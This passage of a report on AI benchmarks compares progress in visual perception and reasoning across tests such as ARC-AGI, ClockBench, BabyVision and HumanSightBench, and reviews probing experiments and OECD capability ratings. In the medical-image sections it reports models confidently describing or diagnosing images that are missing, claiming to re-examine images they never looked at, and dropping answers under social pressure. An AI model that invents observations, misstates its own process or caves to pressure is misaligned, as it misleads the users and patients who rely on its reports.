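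Computer use has also improved a great deal. In 2025, METR couldn't tell whether domains with short horizons would catch up or stagnate. Success on OSWorld has since risen from roughly 12 to 66.3 per cent, within 6 points of human performance, according to Stanford HAI. On a newer version, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6 per cent for the September 2026 model of that name and 65.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These are OpenAI's own measurements on a different set of tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the original OSWorld scores.

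### Mathematics and puzzles

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems for testing mathematical reasoning. Professional mathematicians may need hours or days to solve one problem from Tier 4, its hardest level. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from near zero in 2024 to 31.3 per cent at the end of 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a score of 98 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. Part of the rise may come from a change in the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, released an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all its problems and included a corrected set of 43 Tier 4 problems. Correct solutions can be marked wrong when the answer key contains errors, so the older scores were probably somewhat too low.

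The ARC-AGI puzzles mix perception with reasoning. On ARC-AGI-2, a preview of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1 per cent, and the February 2026 version of the model scored 84.6 per cent.

In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays short games and has to discover the rules by acting. People can solve all the games. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, recorded a best score of 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026, 30.2 per cent in July and 62.7 per cent in September. GPT-6 Astra achieved the September score on the Standard harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model and manages what the model can remember.

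OpenAI reports 99.9 per cent for the same model, using ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which uses memory-management features that OpenAI designed. The two scores are from the same day, so the 37-point difference between them does not reflect progress over time. ARC Prize uses the Standard figure for comparisons with other models, but the higher figure may still better indicate how the complete system performs for a user.

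### Clock faces

High scores on questions with pictures don't always show good perception. MMMU tests models on university-level questions with diagrams, charts and tables. According to Stanford HAI, the best model scored 88.2 per cent in February 2026, close to the 88.6 per cent of the best human experts. But *Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which a model scored 42.9 per cent on MMMU without seeing the pictures. It could answer many of the questions from its knowledge and clues in the wording.

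Clock reading gives models much less room to answer from the wording of the question, which gives no hint of the time. ClockBench contains 180 clock designs and 720 questions. At its launch in September 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3 per cent of the clocks correctly, compared with 89.1 per cent for people, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL led a later leaderboard in ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* with 39.4 per cent. By March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 50.6 per cent.

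People who misread a clock had a median error of 3 minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours, so a user can't treat a model's answer as approximately right. Random guessing on a twelve-hour dial would also produce an error of about three hours.

The scores don't follow general ability. In Stanford HAI's chart, Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the strongest models overall, read 8.9 per cent of the clocks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read 15 per cent, and the company later more than tripled that score within two version numbers. Such a sudden increase would fit developers having neglected the skill and then trained for it, although OpenAI may equally have changed how the model receives images.

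The effect of reasoning is unclear too. On ClockBench, the version of Qwen 3-VL that answers directly scored 39.4 per cent, while the version that reasons first scored 14.4 per cent. Similarly, GPT-5's chat version scored 32.8 per cent, while GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1 per cent. But GPT-5.4 later ranked first with high reasoning effort, so reasoning doesn't prevent a model from reading clocks.

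In an older comparison, OpenAI's o1 answered 80 per cent of questions about pictures of calendars correctly, but gave the exact time for only about 5 per cent of pictures of clocks. The next-best model on the calendar questions scored 47 per cent. Both tasks need perception and a little arithmetic, but a calendar consists of printed numbers, while reading a clock requires telling two hands apart and judging their angles.

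Training on more examples helps only up to a point. In an experiment described by Stanford HAI, Fu and colleagues trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but still failed on photographs of real clocks, distorted dials and thinner hands. When a model confused the hour and minute hands, it also judged their directions less accurately. The improvement looks like the narrow, trained skill that Chollet warned about.

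### BabyVision

BabyVision, which Chen and colleagues published in January 2026, tests a broader range of visual skills than clock reading. Its 388 questions cover 22 types of task, including finding the odd one out, following a line through a tangle, counting stacked blocks and continuing a pattern.

The researchers took the task types from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development. They collected about 4,000 candidate images and dropped those that contained much text or required cultural knowledge. Annotators wrote the questions, and two experts independently checked that each answer was unambiguous and followed mainly from the image. Each score is the average of three runs, with reasoning effort at its highest setting.

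The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7 per cent. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1 per cent. Children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 in each age group, also answered 20 of the questions. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini scored about 20 points below the six-year-olds. The comparison with children is much less reliable than the one with adults, because it uses few questions and all the children came from one school population.

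The averages hide large differences between tasks. Gemini scored 83.3 per cent on one type of line-following question, where several other models scored zero, but only 20.5 per cent on counting stacked blocks, where the adults made no mistakes. In another example, lines connected a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described each line's route in words, switched to the wrong line at a crossing, and swapped two of the bins in its answer.

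Some of these tasks require reasoning as much as perception. Working out how a folded sheet will look when opened takes several steps, even for someone who sees the sheet perfectly. Gemini and GPT-5.2 both scored 67.9 per cent on logic patterns, well above their averages, which suggests that they do better when a picture follows a rule they can put into words. Reasoning helped a little overall. The largest Qwen 3-VL model scored 22.2 per cent in its reasoning version and 19.5 per cent in its direct version, whereas the direct version scored higher on clocks.

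### HumanSightBench

A newer and larger test gives some indication of how fast perception is changing. Su, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HumanSightBench*, tested eight models on 2,876 short questions about images, covering 21 abilities from tracing lines to reading charts. The researchers, most of them at ByteDance, wanted questions that ordinary adults find easy, so they set five conditions:

1. The question is clear.
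2. It has one correct answer.
3. The image alone supports that answer.
4. Three adults each find it independently, within a limit of 60 seconds.
5. Nobody can work it out from the text without the image.

They then removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. GPT-6 Astra did best on the remainder, with 65.6 per cent, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9. No model exceeded 27.5 per cent on counting. The score is pass@3, which credits a model with a question if any of three tries is correct.

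Removing the easy questions exaggerates the overall gap between models and people. If a model correctly answers 900 of 1,000 valid questions and the researchers discard 700 that every model gets right, the model has 200 correct answers among the remaining 300. Its score falls from 90 to 67 per cent without any change in its ability. Su and colleagues don't report how many questions they removed, which models they used for the screening or what threshold they applied, so readers can't correct for the effect. They acknowledge that the scores don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

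Marking a question correct if any of three tries succeeds has the opposite effect. If the tries are independent, a pass@3 score of 65.6 per cent could reflect a single-try accuracy anywhere from 30 to 65.6 per cent. The lower figure applies if every question has the same chance of success, since 1 − 0.7³ is about 0.66, and the higher if the model always succeeds or always fails on a given question. For counting, the range is about 10 to 27.5 per cent. The human standard was far stricter, since all three people normally had to be right. A user who asks a model to count once and doesn't know the true number gets only the single-try accuracy.

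Some of the questions may be hard for people too. One published example asks how many rings in a picture exactly match the colour of a marked ring. The correct answer is 106, and GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121, but many adults would also struggle to count 106 rings correctly in a minute. The researchers' own rules exclude questions that need extensive manual counting.

A reading error in the same study is more worrying for situational awareness. A speech bubble in a comic contains the letters "cirto", but four models, including GPT-6 Astra, read "grito", the Spanish word for a shout, in all three tries. That is the word one would expect in such a bubble. Because the four models agreed, a user who checked one against another would have found no reason to doubt the answer.

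### What the scores show about rates

The table compares the results. Its last column gives the factor by which the odds of a correct answer rose between the two scores. As in the time-horizon example, the odds are the ratio of correct to incorrect answers.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in points | Rise in odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, mathematics | 31.3% (end of 2025) | 98% (September 2026, corrected problems) | 67 | about 108 |
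| ARC-AGI-2, grid puzzles | 45.1% (late 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 40 | 6.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3, games, Standard harness | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 62 | about 335 |
| ClockBench, clock reading | 13.3% (September 2025) | 50.6% (March 2026) | 37 | 6.7 |
| BabyVision, basic visual tasks | – | 49.7% (January 2026) | – | – |
| HumanSightBench, all questions, any of three tries | 37.2% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 65.6% (GPT-6 Astra; paper dated November 2026) | 28 | 3.2 |
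| HumanSightBench, counting, any of three tries | 10.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 27.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | 17 | 3.2 |

The best general-purpose models can solve nearly all of a set of problems that can take mathematicians days, but they still fail at many visual tasks that most adults do in under a minute. The choice of questions affects the size of this gap, but the gap would probably exist anyway. BabyVision also shows it, even though its designers chose questions for what they test and did not remove the ones models could answer.

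The rates are much less certain. Clock reading and ARC-AGI-2 gained about the same number of points and had the same rise in odds, but clock reading took roughly twice as long. The two very large factors in the table are not very informative, because near 0 and 100 per cent, small changes in score change the odds greatly. If the first ARC-AGI-3 score had been 1 per cent instead of 0.5, its factor would have been 166. If GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath, the factor for that benchmark would have been 89 instead of 108.

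Su and colleagues single out counting as the ability with the clearest ceiling, because even models with high overall scores score low on it. But between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the odds of a correct answer rose by the same factor on counting questions as on the whole test. The gain in percentage points looks small mainly because counting scores started so low. This comparison uses only two models and 131 counting questions. It would also be misleading if the researchers had used GPT-5.6 Sol to screen the questions, because removing those it answered correctly would have lowered its score and inflated the later gain.

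No better unit is available yet. Human working time does not work as a unit for perception, as the video results showed. Morris and colleagues calculate z-scores by dividing by the spread of human scores, which is close to zero on questions chosen because people all answer them correctly. Researchers could solve this by including harder visual tasks on which people differ, but the test would then no longer measure the everyday perception that models do poorly on.

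The choice of benchmarks can distort the measured rates of progress in either direction. Researchers tend to build visual tests around current weaknesses, so scores start low and can rise a lot, especially once developers notice the test. METR points out that benchmark designers may also favour domains where they expect progress soon. FrontierMath Tier 4 now has the same ceiling problem as AIME, so perception may appear to gain on reasoning in 2027 even if progress in mathematics doesn't slow.

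These results don't support the expectation that perception advances faster than reasoning in general-purpose models, but they also don't establish that reasoning generally advances faster. The computer-use results fit a pattern in which a weaker ability starts improving later but then improves at a similar rate. The recent gains on HumanSightBench are at least compatible with that pattern.

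## Experiments that separate perception from reasoning

A model can answer a question about an image incorrectly because it misread the image or because it reasoned badly. Researchers can find out which by changing one thing at a time, such as the form of the question, the image or the training data, and seeing which errors disappear.

### The same puzzle in pictures and in words

*VisRes Bench* (Törtei, Dahou and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-5 the same kinds of puzzle as photographs and as text. Each puzzle is a grid of nine photographs with one missing. The rows follow a rule, such as the number of objects rising by one from left to right. The model picks the missing photograph from four options. In the text version, phrases such as "3 blue globes" replace the photographs.

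| Puzzles | Score from photographs | Score from text | Reduction in errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule about one attribute (colour, number or orientation) | 49.8% | 85.0% | 70% |
| Rules about several attributes | 34.4% | 66.0% | 48% |

Törtei and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in turning images into symbols rather than in logic. That fits the results on the simpler puzzles well. On the harder ones, GPT-5 still failed a third of the time when given all the necessary information as text, so its reasoning was also at fault.

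GPT-5 did much better when asked about a single photograph in the grid. It named the colour correctly in 97.6 per cent of cases and the number of objects in 94.2 per cent, but the orientation in only 49.6 per cent. Each puzzle shows eight photographs and four options. If errors are independent, a model that counts the objects in each of these twelve correctly 94.2 per cent of the time will get all the counts right in only 49 per cent of puzzles (0.942¹²). Some puzzles can be solved without all twelve counts, but a model that reads single items well can still describe a whole scene unreliably.

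The colour result is probably too high, because the researchers used GPT-5 to check the colour labels and kept only the images where it agreed with them. They tested people only on simpler picture-matching tasks, where five volunteers averaged about 91 per cent, so there is no human score for the grids. The text also leaves out backgrounds and other irrelevant detail, so the model doesn't have to read the image and has less to do in selecting what is relevant.

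### Describing first, solving second

VisRes Bench gave models correct descriptions, while *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had models write their own for three sets of puzzles that resemble ARC-AGI.

The following puzzle is a simplified version of one in their paper. G stands for green, B for blue, Y for yellow, and a dot for an empty cell.

```
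. . G . .
G G G . .
. . . . .
. . . B Y
. . . B B
```

The yellow cell's position in the small block shows how far to turn the green shape. Suppose the solved examples establish that yellow at the top left means no turn, and that each step clockwise around the block adds a quarter turn clockwise. Yellow is at the top right here, so the shape makes one quarter turn:

```
. G . . .
. G . . .
. G G . .
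. . . B Y
. . . B B
```

In the one-stage setup, the model receives all the images at once and answers. If it misreads the yellow cell as being at the bottom right, it will rotate the shape 180 degrees and give the wrong answer, even though its rule is correct and it performs the rotation correctly.

In the two-stage setup, the model first describes each image separately. For example, it might write that a green shape fills the middle row and the top right cell of the upper left area, and that a two-by-two block at the lower right has its yellow cell at the top right. It can't include the rule in the description because it hasn't seen the other images. In the second stage, it receives all the descriptions and images and tries to solve the puzzle. If the descriptions are right but the answer is wrong, the fault is in the reasoning.

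Describing the images before solving the problem raised GPT-4o's score from 8 to 20 per cent on Mini-ARC, a set of small coloured grids, and from 62 to 73 per cent on Bongard-LOGO, which involves sorting drawings by a shared concept. On ACRE, where the task is to work out which objects make a board light up, it raised the score of the older model LLaVA-1.5 from 22 to 34.5 per cent. With GPT-4o's descriptions instead of its own, LLaVA-1.5 scored 82.5 per cent, not far below the 93 per cent that GPT-4o scored alone. This is the study's best evidence, because the model doing the reasoning stayed the same.

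The researchers also read the models' written reasoning on a sample of puzzles and traced about 80 per cent of failures to perception.

| Puzzles and set-up | Errors | Perception | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mini-ARC, 50 puzzles, one stage | 44 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, two stages | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, 100 puzzles, one stage | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO, two stages | 27 | 13 | 14 |
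| ACRE, 50 puzzles, LLaVA-1.5, one stage | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, LLaVA-1.5 with GPT-4o's descriptions | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The researchers assigned each failure to the earliest step that went wrong, so a puzzle that the model misread and would also have reasoned about badly counts as a perception error. Better perception would therefore not necessarily fix 80 per cent of failures. In the Mini-ARC rows, describing first removed 15 perception errors but added 8 reasoning errors, so the total fell only from 44 to 37.

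Wang and colleagues attribute the whole improvement to perception, but some of it may come from the extra text, which gives the model more steps to work in. Both models are now old, and GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so the 80 per cent figure is weak evidence of how current systems fail.

### Taking the image away

Another approach is to ask the question without the image. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues did this in *Mirage* (2026) with four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their original scores. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On a held-out test from the same benchmark, it outperformed all the leading models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10 per cent.

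As with MMMU, a high score without images shows that the questions give away many of their answers. A model can use the wording, the frequency of each disease, patterns in the wrong options, or its memory of a published test. The score doesn't show that the model ignores an image when it has one, and Asadi and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

The share of its score that a model keeps without images also exaggerates the problem, because it includes lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80 per cent with images and guesses at random without them keeps 62.5 per cent of its score, even if the wording gives no clues. One of the six benchmarks consists of such questions. On four-option medical questions in *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), the small model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 53.9 per cent with images and 36.5 per cent without them. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the images accounted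 for about 17 of its 29 points above chance.

Asadi and colleagues propose discarding every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. On a microscopy benchmark, this removed 77 per cent of the questions and cut GPT-5.1's score from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from random choice among five options. The remaining questions tend to have wording that points to a wrong answer, so the new score is too low for the same kind of reason as on HumanSightBench.

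*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik, 2026) tested newer models on questions from Polish specialist examinations for doctors and dentists. Only GPT-5.6 exceeded an approximate human score. The models still got more useful information from the question text than from the image, and they scored above chance even when they received only the answer options.

Swapping the image is a better test than removing it, because the model still receives an image but the correct answer changes. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) reports such a test of eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. One system answered yes whatever the image. Four used the X-ray, but they repeated about half of their originally correct answers after researchers substituted another patient's X-ray for which the opposite answer was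 true. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) describes similar behaviour with well-known optical illusions. Many models still gave the usual answer after researchers edited the picture to make that answer false.

How a model responds to a missing image matters more to users than its test scores. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 questions about images that didn't exist. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing medical images, it reported disease more often than normal findings, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive such a diagnosis without being warned that the image was missing.

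Challenging a model's answer doesn't reveal whether it relied on the image. *Conviction Without Evidence* (2026) gave a model 60 Italian medical exam questions with the real image or a blank one, then told it that others had agreed on a different answer. The model abandoned 94 per cent of its answers with the real image and 98 per cent with the blank. With the blank image, it noted the problem with the image on 35 of the 60 questions but declined to answer only 4 to 6 of them.

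### Information that a model has but doesn't use

If a model misreads an image, the vision encoder may have lost the relevant detail, or the language model may have failed to use it. Researchers can check with a very simple classifier called a probe. They run labelled images through the model without changing it, save its internal vectors, train the probe to predict the labels from those vectors, and test it on new images. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contained the information.

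In an early example, *Vision language models are blind* (2024), probes on a CLIP encoder's output solved two simple tasks, one about a pair of circles and one about lines on a chart, at least 99.47 per cent of the time, but complete vision language models often failed them. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in harder tasks, such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. The information was still present in the model's later layers, and tuning the prompt recovered only some of the lost accuracy.

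Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how often vision-language models answer wrongly even though they have encoded the correct information. They asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used a probe to check the vectors for the image for evidence of both the object and its correct attribute. The probe detected both in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's.

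A probe can also be fooled, for instance by guessing that a banana is yellow. The researchers therefore calculated a lower bound by blurring or covering the object and running the probe again:

lower bound = 1 − (share of errors with no evidence found) / (share with no evidence found after hiding the object)

Suppose the probe finds no evidence in 30 of 100 errors, and in 75 of the same 100 after the researchers hide the object. The probe therefore detects missing evidence about three-quarters of the time, so the evidence could have been missing in as many as 30 / 0.75 = 40 of the original errors. In at least 60, the model had the evidence and didn't use it. The actual lower bounds were 77.5 per cent for LLaVA and 61.0 per cent for Qwen. They depend on the assumption that the probe detects missing evidence at least as reliably when the model never encoded it as when the researchers have hidden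 the object.

The researchers then made the models attend more strongly to the object in question. The share of errors this corrected was twice as large when the probe had found evidence as when it hadn't, which suggests that the probe was detecting something the models could use.

Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked models whether chest X-rays showed a pneumothorax (a lung collapsed by air outside it). HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B found none of 432 cases, while two other small models found 38 and 67 per cent of them. The failure recurred, even in the 144 largest cases, on a second set of 432 X-rays on which radiologists had outlined the affected area. Sharper images didn't help Qwen on a sample of 100, and a version of Qwen ten times larger found only 4 per cent of cases.

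A probe could still detect pneumothorax from the internal vectors of the two models that failed. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the models represented the finding more weakly than they should have and also suppressed it in their answers. The answers were fluent. For example, HuatuoGPT-Vision often wrote that the lungs were well expanded, and a doctor reading that could not tell it from a correct negative.

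These results weaken the idea that encoders discard the detail, at least for objects and findings of this size. But a probe has an advantage over the complete model because researchers train it on labelled examples of the exact task, which in effect makes it a narrow system built on a general-purpose model's encoder. A probe's success shows that the information was available, but not whether the model could have used it without similar training. Failure is even harder to interpret because, as *MedProb* (2026) points out, the information may be present in a form that a simple probe can't read. Outside researchers can probe only models whose weights are public, so the results come mostly from small open models and may not apply to the strongest commercial ones.

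### Changing what the model learns from

The experiments described so far examine finished models. Han and colleagues trained their own, so they could vary the text a language model learned from before they connected it to a vision encoder. Most of their models had 3 billion parameters and learned from 30 billion tokens of text. When the researchers raised the share of code, mathematics and science, scores on image questions kept improving until that share reached about 75 per cent. A little text describing how things look also helped, but adding more made little difference.

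They then paired the language models with three different encoders. On tests that rely heavily on reasoning, more reasoning text helped by a similar amount with each encoder. On tests of perception, the three encoders showed no common pattern. In another experiment, the researchers removed perception questions from the later training on images, and performance fell most on general image questions and on reading text and charts. Removing reasoning questions affected those skills much less. From these results, they conclude that visual reasoning depends mainly on text, while perception depends more on visual training.

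The evidence for the first half of that conclusion is good for models of this size. The division into two abilities is less well supported. The researchers grouped object counting with the reasoning-heavy tests, although this report classes it as perception. Across 105 models, the two groups of perception tests correlated at only 0.37, and the two groups of reasoning tests at 0.33.

Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a larger trial. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, one with a much higher share of reasoning text. That model gained 2.7 points on general image questions and 2.1 on text and charts, but only 0.7 and 0.3 on the two reasoning-heavy groups. This is a single pair of models whose training text also differed in other ways, so the result doesn't overturn the smaller experiments, but it suggests that text affects perception more than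 they implied.

### Longer reasoning and closer looks

Longer reasoning improved some scores in VisRes Bench. Switching on the reasoning mode of the open model Qwen3-VL-30B raised its score from 28 to 47 per cent on one-attribute puzzles, and from 24 to 31 per cent on both multi-attribute puzzles and picture matching. GPT-5 scored only 1 to 3 points higher with high reasoning effort than with low. The largest gain was on one-attribute puzzles, where the model has to find a simple rule, as one would expect if the extra steps mainly help with reasoning.

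A higher score after longer reasoning doesn't prove that a model has read the image better. In the experiments by Asadi and colleagues, longer reasoning raised accuracy both with and without images. It can also add invented detail. The models wrote convincing descriptions of missing images in their reasoning, and *A Heart Means Recursion* (2026) cites work by Shi and colleagues in which models claimed to re-examine an image without doing so. A phrase such as "looking again at the upper left" is therefore evidence of a second look only if the system retrieved that part of the image.

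Better input helps more reliably, but the gains are limited. Enlarging the images from 512 to 2,048 pixels on each side raised GPT-5's VisRes scores by 6 to 11 points, but it still scored 49 per cent on the one-attribute puzzles. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, 2026) reports that highlighting the relevant region, identified from the model's own attention, consistently improved accuracy in four model families without further training.

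Zooming in does not always help. *SemVink* (2025) used pictures with hidden content that people can see by stepping back. Models missed this content at full resolution but recognised it once the researchers shrank the image. A cropping tool would have made that task harder. Choosing where to look is the difficult part of using such a tool, and the models did not do this in any of these experiments. The results therefore show how much a well-chosen view can help, but not how well models choose one.

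### How cleanly the two abilities separate

Every design that turns images into words is open to the objection that a description already contains some interpretation. In the rotation puzzle, an accurate description could list the colours of all 25 cells. Calling some of them "a green shape" and others "a block with one yellow cell" is just as accurate, but it also picks out the two things that matter. Wang and colleagues deliberately prompted the model to look for the objects, colours and shapes that people notice, so part of the gain they credit to perception may come from this guidance.

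Perception and reasoning also don't divide neatly between the parts of a model. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that in three models with CLIP encoders, the language component largely compensated when researchers limited how much the image vectors could draw on their surroundings. Some of what this report calls perception can therefore take place in the component that also does the reasoning. This also makes it hard to say whether evidence that probes find but the model doesn't use reflects a failure of perception or of reasoning, since the encoder has captured the evidence and the reasoning has not yet gone wrong.

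The objection weakens claims about exact shares, such as the 80 per cent, more than it weakens the experiments. If GPT-5 solves a puzzle from text but fails it from photographs, something went wrong between the image and the words, whatever one calls that step. The distinction is also fairly clear for colours and counts, because any careful person would describe them the same way. It is less clear for medical images. A radiologist who describes a whitish patch as "consolidation", meaning lung filled with fluid or other material, has already done much of the interpretation needed to diagnose pneumonia, so a model that reasons well from that description may still be unable to interpret the X-ray.

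## Capability profiles that rate systems ability by ability

A capability profile rates a system separately on each ability instead of giving it a single score, which can hide which ability is weak. For example, two hypothetical systems read chest X-rays and recommend what to do next. System A describes the image correctly in 90 per cent of cases and, given a correct description, reasons correctly in 50 per cent. For System B, these figures are reversed. Both systems average 70 per cent, and if a case needs both steps and the errors are independent, both get 45 per cent of cases right.

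The two systems suit different users. A hospital whose radiologists already describe every image could give those descriptions to B and get a correct recommendation 90 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for A. A doctor who is confident about treatment and wants a second look at the image would do better with A. The average also doesn't predict success on the whole task, since a third system that scored 70 per cent on each step would get 49 per cent of cases right.

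### The OECD's nine scales

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, released a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators rate AI on nine abilities, with five levels for each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and level 5 means that AI matches everything people can do.

The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* rates the best systems of November 2024 at level 3 for vision; language; creativity; and knowledge, learning and memory. It rates them at level 2 for problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence.

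| Level | Vision | Problem solving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | One task under tightly controlled conditions, such as reading barcodes | Structured problems stated in precise terms, such as equations or logical constraints |
| 2 | Specialised tasks with some variation, such as following a lane | Complex professional problems stated in the field's usual abstractions, including how a system may change over time |
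| 3 | Several subtasks, with some variation in lighting and in how objects look | Problems described in everyday language, including social and ethical ones |
| 4 | Many tasks on many kinds of images, close to human level, with improvement through feedback | Everyday common-sense problems and some professional ones, with learning from past experience |
| 5 | Everything human vision can do | Unstructured real-world problems that involve several fields and social complexity |

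A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024, according to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. The experts looked for the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. They used formal tests where these existed and otherwise relied on competitions, studies of individual systems and their own judgement.

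The rule for assigning a level leaves room for disagreement. In one chapter, a system must reliably have most aspects of the ability described at a level, while in another, AI at a given level can reproduce all of them. The experts placed language models on the border between levels 2 and 3 because the models invented facts, reasoned poorly and couldn't learn as they went along. They chose level 3 because the models met most of the other requirements. Under the stricter rule, the models would be at level 2.

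### Which systems the ratings describe

Vision scored a level higher than problem solving, but the two ratings are based on different systems, so the difference does not clearly support the expectation that AI reads images better than it reasons.

For vision, the OECD's experts sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that worked fairly robustly. Half were at level 2, many were at levels 1 and 3, three reached level 4 and none reached level 5. The experts got similar results when they collected judgements on 32 component abilities, such as detecting objects and analysing motion, from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and ChatGPT-4o. The rating of 3 therefore describes the best reliable applications. Typical level 3 tasks include facial recognition and navigation for autonomous vehicles, so the rating applies mostly to narrow systems.

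The problem-solving rating is based on symbolic programs, which apply explicit logical rules. These include planners such as STRIPS, and model checkers, which test whether a design can ever violate its specification. Symbolic programs outperform people in well-defined areas such as logistics planning. Language models could accept problems described in ordinary language, which is a level 3 ability, but the experts found them brittle and closer to level 1 in the kinds of problems they could handle.

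The OECD profile therefore describes the whole field, and no single system matches it. A hospital can't infer from it that a chatbot is better at perception than at reasoning, because neither the face recogniser nor the logistics planner is part of the chatbot.

Levels aren't comparable across scales either. The experts assigned what AI had achieved to the lower levels and what remained to the upper ones, and the OECD acknowledges that this is partly why every rating came out at 2 or 3. Some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Level 3 in vision and level 2 in problem solving are positions on separate lists of milestones, so the difference between them has no meaning.

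### The missing update

The ratings are also old. The experts considered OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, and judged it still too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. The OECD's *From PISA to AI*, a post by the team behind the indicators, defers assessment of later reasoning models, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to the next edition.

Level 3 includes mathematics and science questions like those in standardised tests, described in everyday terms. Models with gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad seem to meet that part of the description. It is less clear whether they meet the rest, because level 3 also covers social and ethical reasoning, and the rule requires reliable performance. A new panel could reasonably raise the rating for language models by one or two levels.

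The OECD planned its first update for the beginning of 2026. In July 2026 it still described the indicators in its summary as a beta version, with the first full version to come, so the November 2024 ratings appear to be the latest.

OECD (2026) compares the indicators with the requirements of occupations to estimate which jobs AI could affect over the next 5 to 10 years. It finds that AI is closest to meeting the requirements of routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from meeting those of jobs that need judgement in context and complex decisions. Outdated ratings for problem solving would make jobs that depend on reasoning look less exposed than they are.

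### Ten abilities from human psychometrics

A profile of a single model avoids the problem of mixing systems. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human abilities based on decades of intelligence testing. They choose ten broad abilities, adapt human tests for each, and weight each at 10 per cent, so a model can earn up to 10 points per ability.

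| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is stronger at reasoning than at vision, whereas the OECD ratings put vision ahead. The results are compatible because the OECD compared specialised vision systems with symbolic planners, while Hendrycks and colleagues compared two abilities of one general-purpose model from nine months later. The table also roughly indicates how fast each ability improved. Reasoning and visual processing both started at zero, and in the two and a half years between the models, reasoning gained 7 points and visual processing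 4.

The ability names don't exactly match the distinction between perception and reasoning. *A Definition of AGI* defines visual processing as perceiving, analysing, reasoning about, generating and scanning visual information, so a model that sees perfectly but can't draw would lose points. On-the-spot reasoning means solving new problems without relying only on methods learned before. Much of what reasoning models are best at falls under mathematics instead, where GPT-5 gets full marks.

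A score can also rise because a system accepts a new kind of input. GPT-4 scored zero for auditory processing because it did not accept sound, so GPT-5's 6 points there don't measure how fast machine hearing is improving.

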